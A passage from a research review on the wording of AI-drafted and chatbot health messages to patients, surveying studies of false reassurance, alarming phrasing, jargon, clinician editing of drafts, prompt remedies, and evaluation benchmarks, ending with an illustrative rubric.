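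The medical questions came from exams and each had one right answer, so they can't show whether the warm models would tell patients to wait when they should go to hospital. The models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to train models to be warm without losing accuracy.

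## Evidence from real use by patients and clinics

Most of the readers and chatbot users described so far were acting out a scenario or reading about a stranger. Studies of real use follow people who are ill and clinicians who have to sign the replies, but they don't randomly assign who gets which wording. They can show that a fault occurs and how it feels to the person who receives the answer, but not how common it is or what would have happened if the answer had been better.

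### Four weeks of patients' diaries

Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of the health questions they put to chatbots and doctors, and then interviewed them. The patients' conditions ranged from migraine to thyroid cancer, and most used Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Of their 587 diary entries about consultations, 558 involved a chatbot. The researchers did not correct any of the answers during the study.

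All 25 patients described emotional support from a chatbot, and more than half of the entries mentioned it. The comfort often came from an explanation. A woman who worried about frequent dizziness felt reassured when a chatbot suggested low blood pressure and explained why it happens, how to ease it and when to seek care. Another, about to have surgery under general anaesthetic, wrote that friends might comfort her with kind words but that the chatbot also gave "very specific advice". These accounts fit the idea that explanations reassure people better than soothing words do, but they don't show that the explanations were right. The chatbot that suggested low blood pressure was presumably guessing.

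Patients also valued the tone of the answers. The woman with dizziness said that her heart skips a beat when a doctor frowns, and that the chatbot was gentler. Another patient feared that doctors would judge her for needing a gynaecological check, but went for one after a chatbot encouraged her to. Consultations in large Chinese hospitals often last only a few minutes, so these patients were comparing chatbots with rushed doctors. Patients who have more time with their doctor might be less impressed.

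The sharpest complaints came from a 21-year-old woman with a perforated eardrum. She found the chatbot's sympathy formulaic and compared it to a "player" (someone who dates several people at once) "who just repeats the same lines to everyone". In her first entry, she wrote that it had warned her an ear infection could affect the cranial nerves and that too much coffee would make it worse, and that it "made my condition sound so serious".

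Two entries later, she said she had gone straight to hospital for an ear examination because of the warning about her nerves. On another day she complained that a chatbot kept telling her to see a doctor when she wanted advice for home, but also described the chatbot as a friend who was always there. A one-time questionnaire about whether she liked the chatbot's tone would have missed most of this.

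It is hard to say whether the warning about her nerves counts as alarming wording. Ear infections can spread to nearby nerves, but this is rare, and her diary doesn't record whether the chatbot said it was rare. She did have a damaged eardrum and needed someone to look at it. A calmer sentence, such as "A doctor should look inside your ear today", might have sent her to hospital just as quickly, but there is no way to tell from her diary.

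Several complaints were about length and vagueness. One patient who already felt unwell got rambling answers and "felt even worse". Another asked about dizziness after an operation and got a list of causes, including anaemia, but couldn't tell whether any of them applied to her. Her doctor told her she was weak from surgery and her blood pressure dropped when she stood up, and advised her to sit for three minutes before getting up. Participants in the HELP-Med trial had the same trouble choosing from a list.

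The patients were not typical. They were 25 years old on average, 21 of them were women, nearly all had degrees, and all had used chatbots for their health before. The researchers dropped ten other people whose entries were too short or irrelevant, which may have removed some who had little use for a chatbot. They also paid participants $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for days without one, which gave people a reason to ask more questions than usual.

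Cao and colleagues worry about "misplaced calm", in which a gentle, thorough answer reassures a patient who needs urgent care. They describe no such case, but a diary is a poor way to find one, because a patient who has been falsely reassured will write that they felt reassured, just as a patient with a harmless symptom would.

### Why family doctors rewrite model text

Super, Bawa and Asan interviewed eight Dutch and seven American primary care physicians between February and June 2025 for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026). All the physicians had used a language model in their practice. They gave three main reasons for rewriting the model's text before sending it.

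One complaint from physicians was that the writing didn't sound like them. An American trainee in family medicine said that it was "not as conversational as I would like it to be" and that it added words people don't normally use. They also worried that their messages would become less personal.

A Dutch doctor who was unsure how to answer a patient's online question asked a medical chatbot, then reworded its reply to make it more patient-friendly. Other physicians, however, praised models for simplifying jargon. One trainee disliked the models' unusual words but could also imagine a model making medical language "a lot more colloquial". These opinions are compatible if a model replaces "haemoptysis" but still writes "it is advisable to" where a doctor would write "you should".

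The last reason was accuracy. An American family doctor said that when ChatGPT improved the style of a message, it sometimes changed the meaning by accident through "how the words are arranged". He meant his messages in general, not only those to patients. He also worried that busy colleagues would habitually accept a model's output and miss its errors. Radiologists found the same accidental changes of meaning in simplified scan reports.

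Not everyone wanted a more restrained tone. One American physician found a model's answers friendlier and more empathetic than a nurse's, "but not always". These doctors were less hostile to empathetic wording from a model than the clinicians at Aberdeen were, perhaps because they could delete whatever they disliked.

Super and colleagues recruited many of the physicians through their own contacts and referrals, and a third had an important IT role or special IT knowledge, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The interviews also rely on what doctors remember doing. Nobody compared the messages before and after editing, so a doctor who thinks he edits carefully may send most drafts unchanged.

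### How often clinicians use draft replies

Record systems can log what clinicians do with each draft, so studies don't have to rely on clinicians' memory. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) followed 75 health workers in New York for ten months. The workers started from a draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved the prompts.

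Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found almost the same rate of use at Stanford, an average of 20% after five weeks. *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a study of the language in such drafts, reports that clinicians used 2,264 of the 21,073 drafts they were shown (11%), and that use fell over time.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher rate at a Dutch hospital, where clinicians chose the draft as a template in 58% of cases. Some of these clinicians then deleted more than 90% of the text. Those who kept more than 10% kept about 86%. Clinicians apparently either keep most of a draft or discard it.

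Mandal's team also found that clinicians tended to prefer drafts that were shorter, easier to read and more informative, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Slightly more empathetic drafts were also more popular overall, but physicians leaned towards concise, neutral text while support staff preferred a warmer tone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which nurses were the keenest group, and more than 90% of them thought the drafts improved empathy and tone.

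Physicians also disagree with one another about tone. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024) quotes some San Diego physicians who disliked the "overly nice" tone and one who enjoyed it because "it makes me feel better sending it". This last comment describes a benefit to the sender, which the patient may or may not share.

These are all clinicians' preferences. A hurried clinician may choose a draft because it is short, clear and pleasant, even if it leaves out a warning. A pleasant draft may also fail to respond to the patient. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (2025), an analysis of drafts for primary care, found that the drafts contained many expressions of respect but often failed to ask suitable follow-up questions, match the information to what the patient needed, or recognise emotion.

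### Whether drafts save time

A clinician in a hurry is more likely to leave a bad phrase in a draft. The New York team found that replies took a median of 331 seconds when clinicians started from a draft and 355 seconds when they didn't, a difference of about 7%. Clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have picked the easier messages, so the drafts themselves may have saved less than 24 seconds.

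Reading unused drafts also takes time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the team's estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. These clinicians passed over about four drafts for each one they used. By a rough calculation, spending six seconds on each of those four would cancel out the 24 seconds saved. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

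Other clinics had similar results. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading, writing or reply time. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians wrote faster when they kept the draft but took longer to read before acting, so their total time stayed about the same. In San Diego, clinicians spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but their reply time didn't change.

*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a newer study of a drafting tool. The study linked adopting the tool to slower turnaround but linked using it to faster replies, and found no drop in after-hours work. One would expect this if drafts help with the messages they suit and slow clinicians down on the rest.

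Staff at Stanford reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion even though they saved no time. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. These logs don't show whether tired clinicians edit more or less carefully when they have a draft in front of them.

Physicians seem to spend the most time per message where wording matters most. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians change drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many of them. A clinic could reasonably let a model draft appointment messages and have a doctor explain worrying results, though the scheduling drafts evidently need work too.

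### The Dartmouth estimate of editing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing model drafts would need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written. The team timed no clinicians and sent no drafts to patients. The paper therefore supports a narrower claim than Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, which reported in July 2026 that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves.

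The researchers started with 146,000 exchanges from the patient portal of a rural health system and set aside about 2,000 to build their tests. A model drafted a reply to each test message. An automated judge then checked whether the draft contained the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply. Content missing from the draft counted as text the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft counted as text to delete.

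The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain. On 100 partly synthetic messages, about 20% of what it drafted matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts contained about 43% of what the clinician wrote. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the combined score of 0.26 as 26% less editing. That seems optimistic, because the clinician would still have to read the draft, delete about four-fifths of it and write more than half of the reply.

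However, low overlap doesn't mean that a draft was bad. When the team used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, so Gemini's drafts were about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's would have been. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences in taste and judgement between clinicians.

The more useful result is what kinds of content the drafts contained. These figures compare clinicians with three small models that had minimal instructions.

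| Content | Clinicians' replies (%) | Model drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85 | 94 |
| Questions about symptoms | 36 | 2 |
| Questions about medication | 30 | 5 |
| Medical assessment | 34 | 89 |
| Medical planning | 19 | 82 |
| What to do if things change | 22 | 18 |

The models gave explanations and advice where clinicians asked questions. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft doesn't sound unkind or careless, but it explains the nausea before anyone has checked for a more important cause, and a patient who accepted that explanation might not mention a missed period.

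The 85% for empathy is probably higher than ordinary clinicians would reach, because in two of the three sets of test messages, the team paid clinicians to write replies guided by a list of themes that included empathy. The table's results also come from small, old models, and larger ones may ask more questions.

The last row of the table is close to safety-netting. Clinicians agreed very little about when to include it, and some told the team that such plans burden patients more than they help. This makes it hard to count their omission as a model's error, since training a model on these replies would lead it to leave them out most of the time.

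Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the paper's authors, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. He also says physicians he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth says the team has not yet studied how long editing takes.

### When an answer changed what a patient did

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest published case of false reassurance. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain, and a stroke can follow within days. The patient had double vision after a heart procedure. ChatGPT told him that vision problems could follow the procedure and usually passed, and he put off going to hospital.

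ChatGPT's answer may well be true of most people who have trouble with their vision after such a procedure, but it gave a man with a possible emergency a reason to wait. He decided to stay at home, and might have done so anyway, as people often do when a symptom goes away by itself. ChatGPT did not cause the attack and contributed at most to the delay, during which he was untreated and at risk of a stroke. The paper's title blames ChatGPT for the delay, which is plausible, but a single case can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT's answer.

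The diaries that Cao and colleagues collected include milder examples, none with any reported harm.

| What the chatbot wrote | What the patient did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An ear infection could affect the cranial nerves, so have an ear examination | Went to hospital at once | She had a perforated eardrum, but nobody knows whether waiting would have hurt her |
| Harmless changes may last a day or two, while worrying ones last over three days and come with abdominal pain | Decided that hers was harmless | The paper doesn't report an outcome |
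| One seven-day round of a treatment for vaginitis is enough, and more could damage the tissue | Decided against further rounds that month | Her doctor later agreed that this was a reasonable option |

A doctor would probably notice a gap in the middle example. A patient whose symptom lasts five days without pain fits neither description, and she could easily assume she can keep waiting because it doesn't hurt. A safer instruction would give one limit, such as seeing a doctor if the change lasts more than three days, whether or not it hurts.

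Case reports can't show how often these answers cause harm, because doctors write up only a few of the cases they see and don't know how many people asked the same question and came to no harm. They probably also overrepresent false reassurance compared with alarming wording. A patient who is falsely reassured and waits too long may end up in hospital, where a doctor can ask why, but there is little reason to publish a report about a patient who lost sleep over a frightening answer and then got a normal test result.

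## Trials of prompts, rewriting and clinician review as remedies

The easiest remedy for bad wording is a better prompt, since a clinic can tell a model to use plain words or avoid false comfort without retraining it. The clinic can also have the model rewrite a doctor's answer instead of composing its own, or have a doctor check what the model wrote. Researchers have tried all three remedies, but few have measured false reassurance or alarm directly.

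### Rules for editing a doctor's reply

*From Generation to Collaboration*, the study in which urologists marked false assurance and needless fear, tested models as editors of doctors' replies. The team, mostly from the Mayo Clinic, took 163 messages from men whose prostates had been removed because of cancer, along with the doctors' replies, which averaged 66 words. It asked four models to make each reply more empathetic while preserving its meaning and style.

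Two urologists then read the 163 replies edited by one model, Llama 3.1, and flagged 32. Most often, in 13 replies, the model had suggested follow-up care that the doctor had not. Such a suggestion can make a patient think something is wrong, even though it sounds caring. Another 11 replies contained guesses or errors about the patient's condition, and four contained advice nobody had asked for.

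The team responded by adding rules to the prompt. Under them, the model must not add:

- medical facts, assumptions or diagnoses that the doctor did not state
- follow-up suggestions, advice, warnings or treatment instructions
- false reassurance or overconfidence
- unnecessary doubt, fear or alarming language

The model must also keep the reply roughly the same length and change only what it needs to. It must show empathy through tone and acknowledgement, not extra medical content.

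These rules deal directly with false reassurance and alarm, and the length limit leaves less room for sentiment. They do little about jargon, because the model has to keep the doctor's style and may not add facts. They also prevent the model from adding safety-netting advice, such as when the patient should call, if the doctor forgot to include it, although the model could usefully point out the omission to the doctor.

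The team used two scores to check whether an edit kept the doctor's meaning. Recall is the share of the doctor's facts that the edited reply still contains, and precision is the share of facts in the edited reply that the doctor's version supports. If a doctor's reply has 10 facts, and the edited reply keeps 9 and adds 3, recall is 9/10 = 0.90 and precision is 9/12 = 0.75. The results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

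| How the model produced the reply | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the doctor's reply under the rules | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Edited the doctor's reply with the simple instruction | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Wrote its own reply from the patient's question | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The table covers only the 14 questions that a doctor could answer from general knowledge. The other 149 required the patient's records. With so few questions, the small advantage of the rules could be due to chance. The low scores in the last row mean that the model's own replies contained different facts from the doctor's, but they weren't necessarily wrong.

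The scores can also miss false reassurance. Gemini extracted the facts from each reply and was instructed to ignore emotional support. One example in its instructions begins "Don't worry, we'll get through this together", and the list of extracted facts omits that sentence. An editor could therefore add "don't worry" to a reply about a worrying result without lowering either score. The urologists found two cases of false assurance, and this method detected one of them. They reviewed only edits made with the simple instruction, so nobody knows how many such cases the rules would have prevented.

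Prompts that asked for more empathy produced more unsupported content. When the team changed "empathic" to "high empathic" and then "extreme empathic", Gemini's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and 0.78, while recall stayed about the same. The model kept what the doctor had said but added new claims. Short replies were the most prone to this, at least with the weaker models. Mistral's precision was 0.65 for short replies and 0.88 for long ones. Editing also sometimes removed personal details, such as a reference to an earlier conversation, which may comfort a patient more than a stock phrase does.

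### Writing an answer or rewriting one

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, compared a base prompt, an empathy prompt and a rewriting prompt on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 50 questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites and 50 from the medical question site iCliniq.

The names of the prompts are misleading. The base prompt instructed the model to answer "in a formal, scientific tone, in the third person". The empathy prompt requested simple language, short sentences and a low Flesch-Kincaid score, but didn't mention empathy or feelings. The comparison is therefore between formal and plain writing, and the second prompt unsurprisingly lowered the reading grade. The rewriting prompt gave the model the existing answer and requested clear language and a supportive tone, with no new information.

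These are GPT-5's results on the iCliniq questions.

| | Very negative in tone (%) | Reading grade | Accuracy, rated by experts (1–5) | Trust, rated by patients (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers | 6 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 4.60 |
| Base (formal) prompt | 28 | 17.6 | 4.5 | 4.70 |
| "Empathy" (plain-language) prompt | 16 | 13.1 | 3.5 | 4.85 |
| Rewriting the doctor's answer | 0 | 10.7 | 3.0 | 4.95 |

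Patients trusted the rewritten answers most, while the experts rated them the least accurate. The expert scores are too unreliable for this to be alarming. The accuracy score of 3.0 has a standard deviation of 2.83, which is exactly what two raters would produce if one gave a 1 and the other a 5. One expert apparently found the rewritten answers fully accurate and the other completely inaccurate.

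On the government website questions, all three of GPT-5's methods scored 4.0 for accuracy. Patients' preference for rewriting was much clearer there than on the iCliniq questions. Their trust rose from 2.5 for the original web text to 4.5 for GPT-5's rewrite. Doctors on iCliniq were already writing to a particular person, which left less to improve.

The general-purpose program used to measure negative tone is a poor guide to alarming phrasing. It labelled 82% of Claude's formal answers to the website questions very negative, which Barone and colleagues attribute to cautious hedging rather than distressing content. Rewriting did not always make the tone milder. On the same questions, the program labelled 37% of the original answers very negative, compared with 22% of GPT-5's rewrites and 56% of Claude's. A fall could mean that the model described a danger more gently or that it played the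 danger down.

A second program labelled each answer with its main emotion. For the iCliniq questions, the label was "caring" for 33% of the doctors' answers and 92% of the versions rewritten by Mixtral, an older open model. Patients rated the tone of those versions highly, but the clinicians in Aberdeen who objected to sentimental emails might have rated it lower.

To check that the meaning was preserved, the team compared whole texts using a similarity measure that gives identical texts a score of 1. Rewritten answers scored highest, at up to 0.93, but this was almost guaranteed because the model was given the original. Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the score can miss an incorrect dose. It would probably also miss a change from "most are harmless" to "almost all are harmless".

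### One worked example

Showing a model a good example seems safer than describing one. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested this at a German cancer centre in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*. They wanted plain German versions of reports from molecular tumour boards, which are groups of specialists who recommend treatment based on genetic changes in a patient's cancer. Because of data protection rules, they used eight open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

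Each model wrote the reports once from instructions alone and once with an expert-written example for each section. By automatic measures, all eight models' texts were closer to the expert's wording and slightly easier to read when the models had the examples.

Seven oncologists then marked errors in 25 pairs of reports by Llama 3.3, the model with the best automatic scores. They found critical errors, meaning ones that could harm the patient, in 5 of the 25 reports written without the example and 10 of the 25 written with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but in six reports the model had copied content from the example that didn't apply to the patient. One tumour board had recommended assessing a patient for a clinical trial, but the model left this out and recommended olaparib, the drug in the example.

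Pakull and colleagues suggest first extracting and checking the facts about the patient, then writing the explanation from those facts alone. This should make copying less likely, though they have not tested it.

The two measures of difficulty also gave conflicting results. A German readability formula scored Llama's reports at about 10.7, marginally easier than the expert's 10.9. A program trained to judge complexity rated them as more complex, at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.8 for the expert's. Llama had apparently shortened the sentences without making the genetics easier to follow.

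The oncologists sorted errors into factual mistakes, omissions, unnecessary content and language problems. They had no separate category for false reassurance or alarm, so an oncologist who objected to a soothing phrase would have had to record it under one of these four. No patients rated the reports.

Pakull and colleagues' scheme handles explanations better than the Mayo scores do for patients who can't understand the original. It allows added explanations and counts missing ones as omissions, whereas under the Mayo scores a model that explained a medical term could score lower on precision for adding a fact.

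### A chatbot configured to match its scoring sheet

In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, Al-Haddad, Al-Karadsheh and Hassona (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT 5.2 with a version they had configured for cosmetic dentistry. Both answered 80 questions about whitening, veneers, implants and aligners. They instructed the configured version to write at a sixth- to eighth-grade level, give practical advice, sound empathetic, use clear headings and end with a disclaimer telling the reader to consult a dentist.

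Two specialists scored the answers on a 20-point scale that rewarded those same five features. The configured version averaged 17.95 and the ordinary one 9.55. This shows that ChatGPT can follow detailed instructions, but it gives little evidence of whether patients are better off. Al-Haddad and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between instructions and scoring probably enlarged the gap.

The disclaimer accounted for up to 4 of the 8.4 points between the configured and ordinary answers, since all 80 configured answers had one and none of the ordinary answers did. A general line about consulting a dentist is not safety-netting. The average reading grade fell from 9.1 to 6.1, but only 37.5% of the configured answers were in the target range, because many were too simple. The team worries that a very simple answer about veneers could leave out that the procedure is irreversible.

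An answer gets full marks for tone on the scale if it is "Reassuring & Professional", so a falsely reassuring answer could outscore an honest one. A separate safety audit found critical problems in one configured answer and three ordinary ones. The audit covered only major factual errors and failures to mention reasons not to have a treatment. It deliberately excluded over-reassurance and persuasive wording, which is a large gap because patients in this field are often deciding whether to have an irreversible procedure that they don't medically need.

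### What doctors keep from a draft

If instructions can't reliably prevent these faults, a doctor can check each message before it is sent. Chen, Guevara and colleagues published an early test of this, first as a preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), and then in a journal as *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024). The study used GPT-4, so its error rates are out of date, but its findings about doctors may be less so.

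In one study, researchers used GPT-4 to invent 100 messages from cancer patients, and an oncologist corrected them. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send. The six were not told where the drafts came from, and they attributed 31% of the drafts to a human.

| | Average words | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|
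| Doctors' own replies | 34 | 67 |
| GPT-4's drafts | 169 | 45 |
| Drafts after doctors edited them | 160 | 46 |

Doctors who edited the text removed only nine words on average and left it almost as hard to read, as measured by Flesch Reading Ease. The same doctors wrote short, easy replies when they started from scratch.

This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, but length and difficulty alone are weak evidence for it. The team asked the doctors for acceptable replies, not short ones, and the doctors judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without changes. Doctors may also be glad to send a fuller explanation that they didn't have to type.

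The content of the replies is better evidence. Doctors writing their own replies more often told patients to come in or said what they would do next, while GPT-4's drafts more often explained the condition, suggested self-care and included a plan in case things changed. The edited replies resembled the drafts in these respects. Doctors' agreement on what a reply should contain also rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a chance-corrected scale, after they read a draft. If they had used the drafts only to phrase their own opinions, their agreement should have stayed about the same.

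Some of this influence may be good for patients. A plan in case things change is close to safety-netting, and a 34-word reply has little room for it. But a patient who needs to be seen today is worse off with a list of symptoms to watch for. The doctors corrected some drafts to fix this, and "to come in" was among the phrases they tended to add. In the preprint, edited replies recommended urgent care less often than the doctors' own replies did, but the difference was significant in only one of the two sets of replies the team analysed.

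The two versions of the paper seem to disagree about harm because the preprint's abstract evidently gives the wrong count. It reports that unedited drafts could lead to "severe harm or death" in 11 of 156 cases, or 7.7%, but 11 of 156 is 7.1%. The results in both versions list 11 ratings of possible severe harm and one of possible death, and these 12 ratings are 7.7% of 156. The 156 ratings cover only 100 drafts, because two doctors rated 56 of them, so the share of drafts that worried a doctor could be somewhat different.

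Chen and colleagues reported that most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. A doctor who edits only for tone and factual errors could miss this. The eye surgeons in India who left most of GPT-4o's drafts unchanged were answering much less dangerous questions.

### Explaining that a patient may die

Doctors' revisions seem to have been much heavier in a study of intensive care, where the wording matters more. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios about patients close to death in a Japanese hospital, with 15 questions from patients or relatives. Each question got an answer from a doctor, one from GPT-5 and a GPT-5 draft revised by a doctor. Thirty doctors and nurses and 15 lay people rated all three without knowing which was which.

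| Median rating (1–5) | Doctor alone | GPT-5 alone | Doctor revising GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, rated by clinicians | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy, rated by clinicians | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, rated by lay people | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The revised drafts received the highest ratings on every measure, and scored more than a point higher on empathy than replies doctors wrote alone. GPT-5 alone did not clearly score higher than the doctors on empathy, unlike the chatbots in many earlier comparisons. One reason may be that these doctors were told to be clear and empathetic.

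Doctors working with a model wrote better answers than either did alone, but the design can't show that the model helped, because different doctors wrote the unaided answers. Only seven intensive care specialists took part, so a few good writers among those revising drafts could explain much of the gap. The team assigned the specialists at random, but that doesn't reliably balance such a small group.

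The revised answers were also drafted and then revised, and most writing improves with revision. A fair test would have some doctors revise a colleague's draft and others revise the model's. Kokita and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they did not analyse what the doctors changed.

The doctors seem to have changed the drafts a lot, judging by length. GPT-5's unedited answers had a median of 234 Japanese characters, while the revised drafts, which started from the same prompt, had a median of 499. In Boston, editing had made the drafts slightly shorter. The specialists in Japan had a list of the clinical points each answer should cover, which may have given them a reason to add to the draft instead of accepting it. Length doesn't explain the gaps in the ratings, since adjusting for it hardly changed them.

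None of the raters was a relative of the patient, and they saw the three answers side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences. The study also combined everything about tone into one empathy score, so a revised answer could have scored well either because it was kind about the patient's approaching death or because it made the death sound less likely.

### Testing models before release

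Developers and hospitals also need a way to compare models before patients use them. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had eight models explain discharge instructions to simulated patients played by another model. The 320 cases came from real hospital records, and the simulated patients varied in education, memory and personality. An automated judge scored each conversation.

Two of the scales concern wording. Clarity covers whether the model is easy to understand, avoids unexplained jargon and sticks to one topic at a time. Responsiveness covers how well it addresses the patient's concerns, questions and emotions. All three GPT-5 models in the test, including GPT-5.5, scored at least 4.87 out of 5 on both.

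The simulated patients learned much less than those scores suggest. After the conversation, they answered questions about their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up, and those taught by GPT-5.5, the best model, averaged 0.72 out of 1. The average was 0.53 for distrustful patients and 0.80 for neutral ones. GPT-5.4 mini got a nearly perfect score for clarity even though it wrote at a grade level of 10.6, above the sixth- to eighth-grade target.

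The judge and the doctors who checked its work agreed that the conversations were generally good, but their rankings correlated at only 0.28. The correlation between two doctors was no higher, at 0.21. Jang and colleagues conclude that the clarity scale needs a sharper definition. A separate safety audit checks each medical claim but leaves out small talk and expressions of rapport, so it could miss "you have nothing to worry about" for the same reason as the Mayo scores. The HELP-Med trial showed that people behave differently from simulated patients, so the comprehension scores may not apply to real patients.

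For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations. A model checks whether an answer meets the criteria, adding points for good features and subtracting points for bad ones. Communication quality is one of the five areas covered, alongside accuracy, completeness, awareness of context and following instructions.

Criteria written for a specific case can be much more precise than "is this clear?" A doctor could write one that subtracts points from any answer telling a patient with crushing chest pain to rest and see how it goes. But the test catches false reassurance only where a doctor wrote such a criterion, and the error may then be scored under accuracy instead of communication. A model's total score could also rise because its answers became more complete, even if their wording did not improve.

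### A sample rubric for all four faults

A rubric could catch all four faults by combining what readers take from a message with a doctor's comparison of the message and the facts. Here is an invented message about the lung scan described at the start, in which most such spots are harmless and a few are early cancer:

"Great news! Your scan shows only a tiny pulmonary nodule, so please don't worry. We will repeat the scan in six months, because a missed cancer can spread and kill. My heart goes out to you at this difficult time. If you have haemoptysis, call the clinic the same day."

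Suppose 20 lay readers and a doctor assess it, with these invented results.

| Fault | What the raters do | Passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Readers say in their own words what the scan found and what should make them call | At least 18 get both right | 6 do |
| False reassurance | Readers say how likely the spot is to be cancer and whether the second scan matters | At most 1 rules out cancer or would skip the scan | 8 do |
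| Alarming phrasing | Readers say how likely the spot is to be cancer, and the doctor marks any danger stated too harshly | At most 2 think it is probably cancer, and the doctor marks nothing | 7 do, and the doctor marks "spread and kill" |
| Sentimental empathy | Readers mark any expression of feeling that seems excessive, and the doctor says whether they would send it | At most 5 mark the same line, and the doctor would send it | 11 mark "My heart goes out to you", and the doctor would not |

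The doctor also compares the message with the scan report and marks anything missing, understated or overstated. Here, the doctor would note that the message omits how often these spots turn out to be cancer, which helps explain why some readers were too calm and others too frightened.

The rubric counts readers instead of averaging their answers. Eight people thought they were safe and seven thought they probably had cancer, so the average estimate could look about right even though only five understood the risk. The rubric also has no total score, and a message that fails on any fault needs rewriting. On a 20-point scale, a warm tone and tidy headings could make up for a warning that nobody understood.

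A model that always sounds calm would pass this test on harmless findings, so the test must also include serious cases, where readers ought to be concerned. Recruiting 20 readers for every message would be impractical, but a hospital could test a few dozen messages this way before adopting a model and again after each major update. The pass marks are judgement calls that nobody has tested. The pass mark for false reassurance is the strictest because an early cancer could go undetected if a reader skips the second scan.
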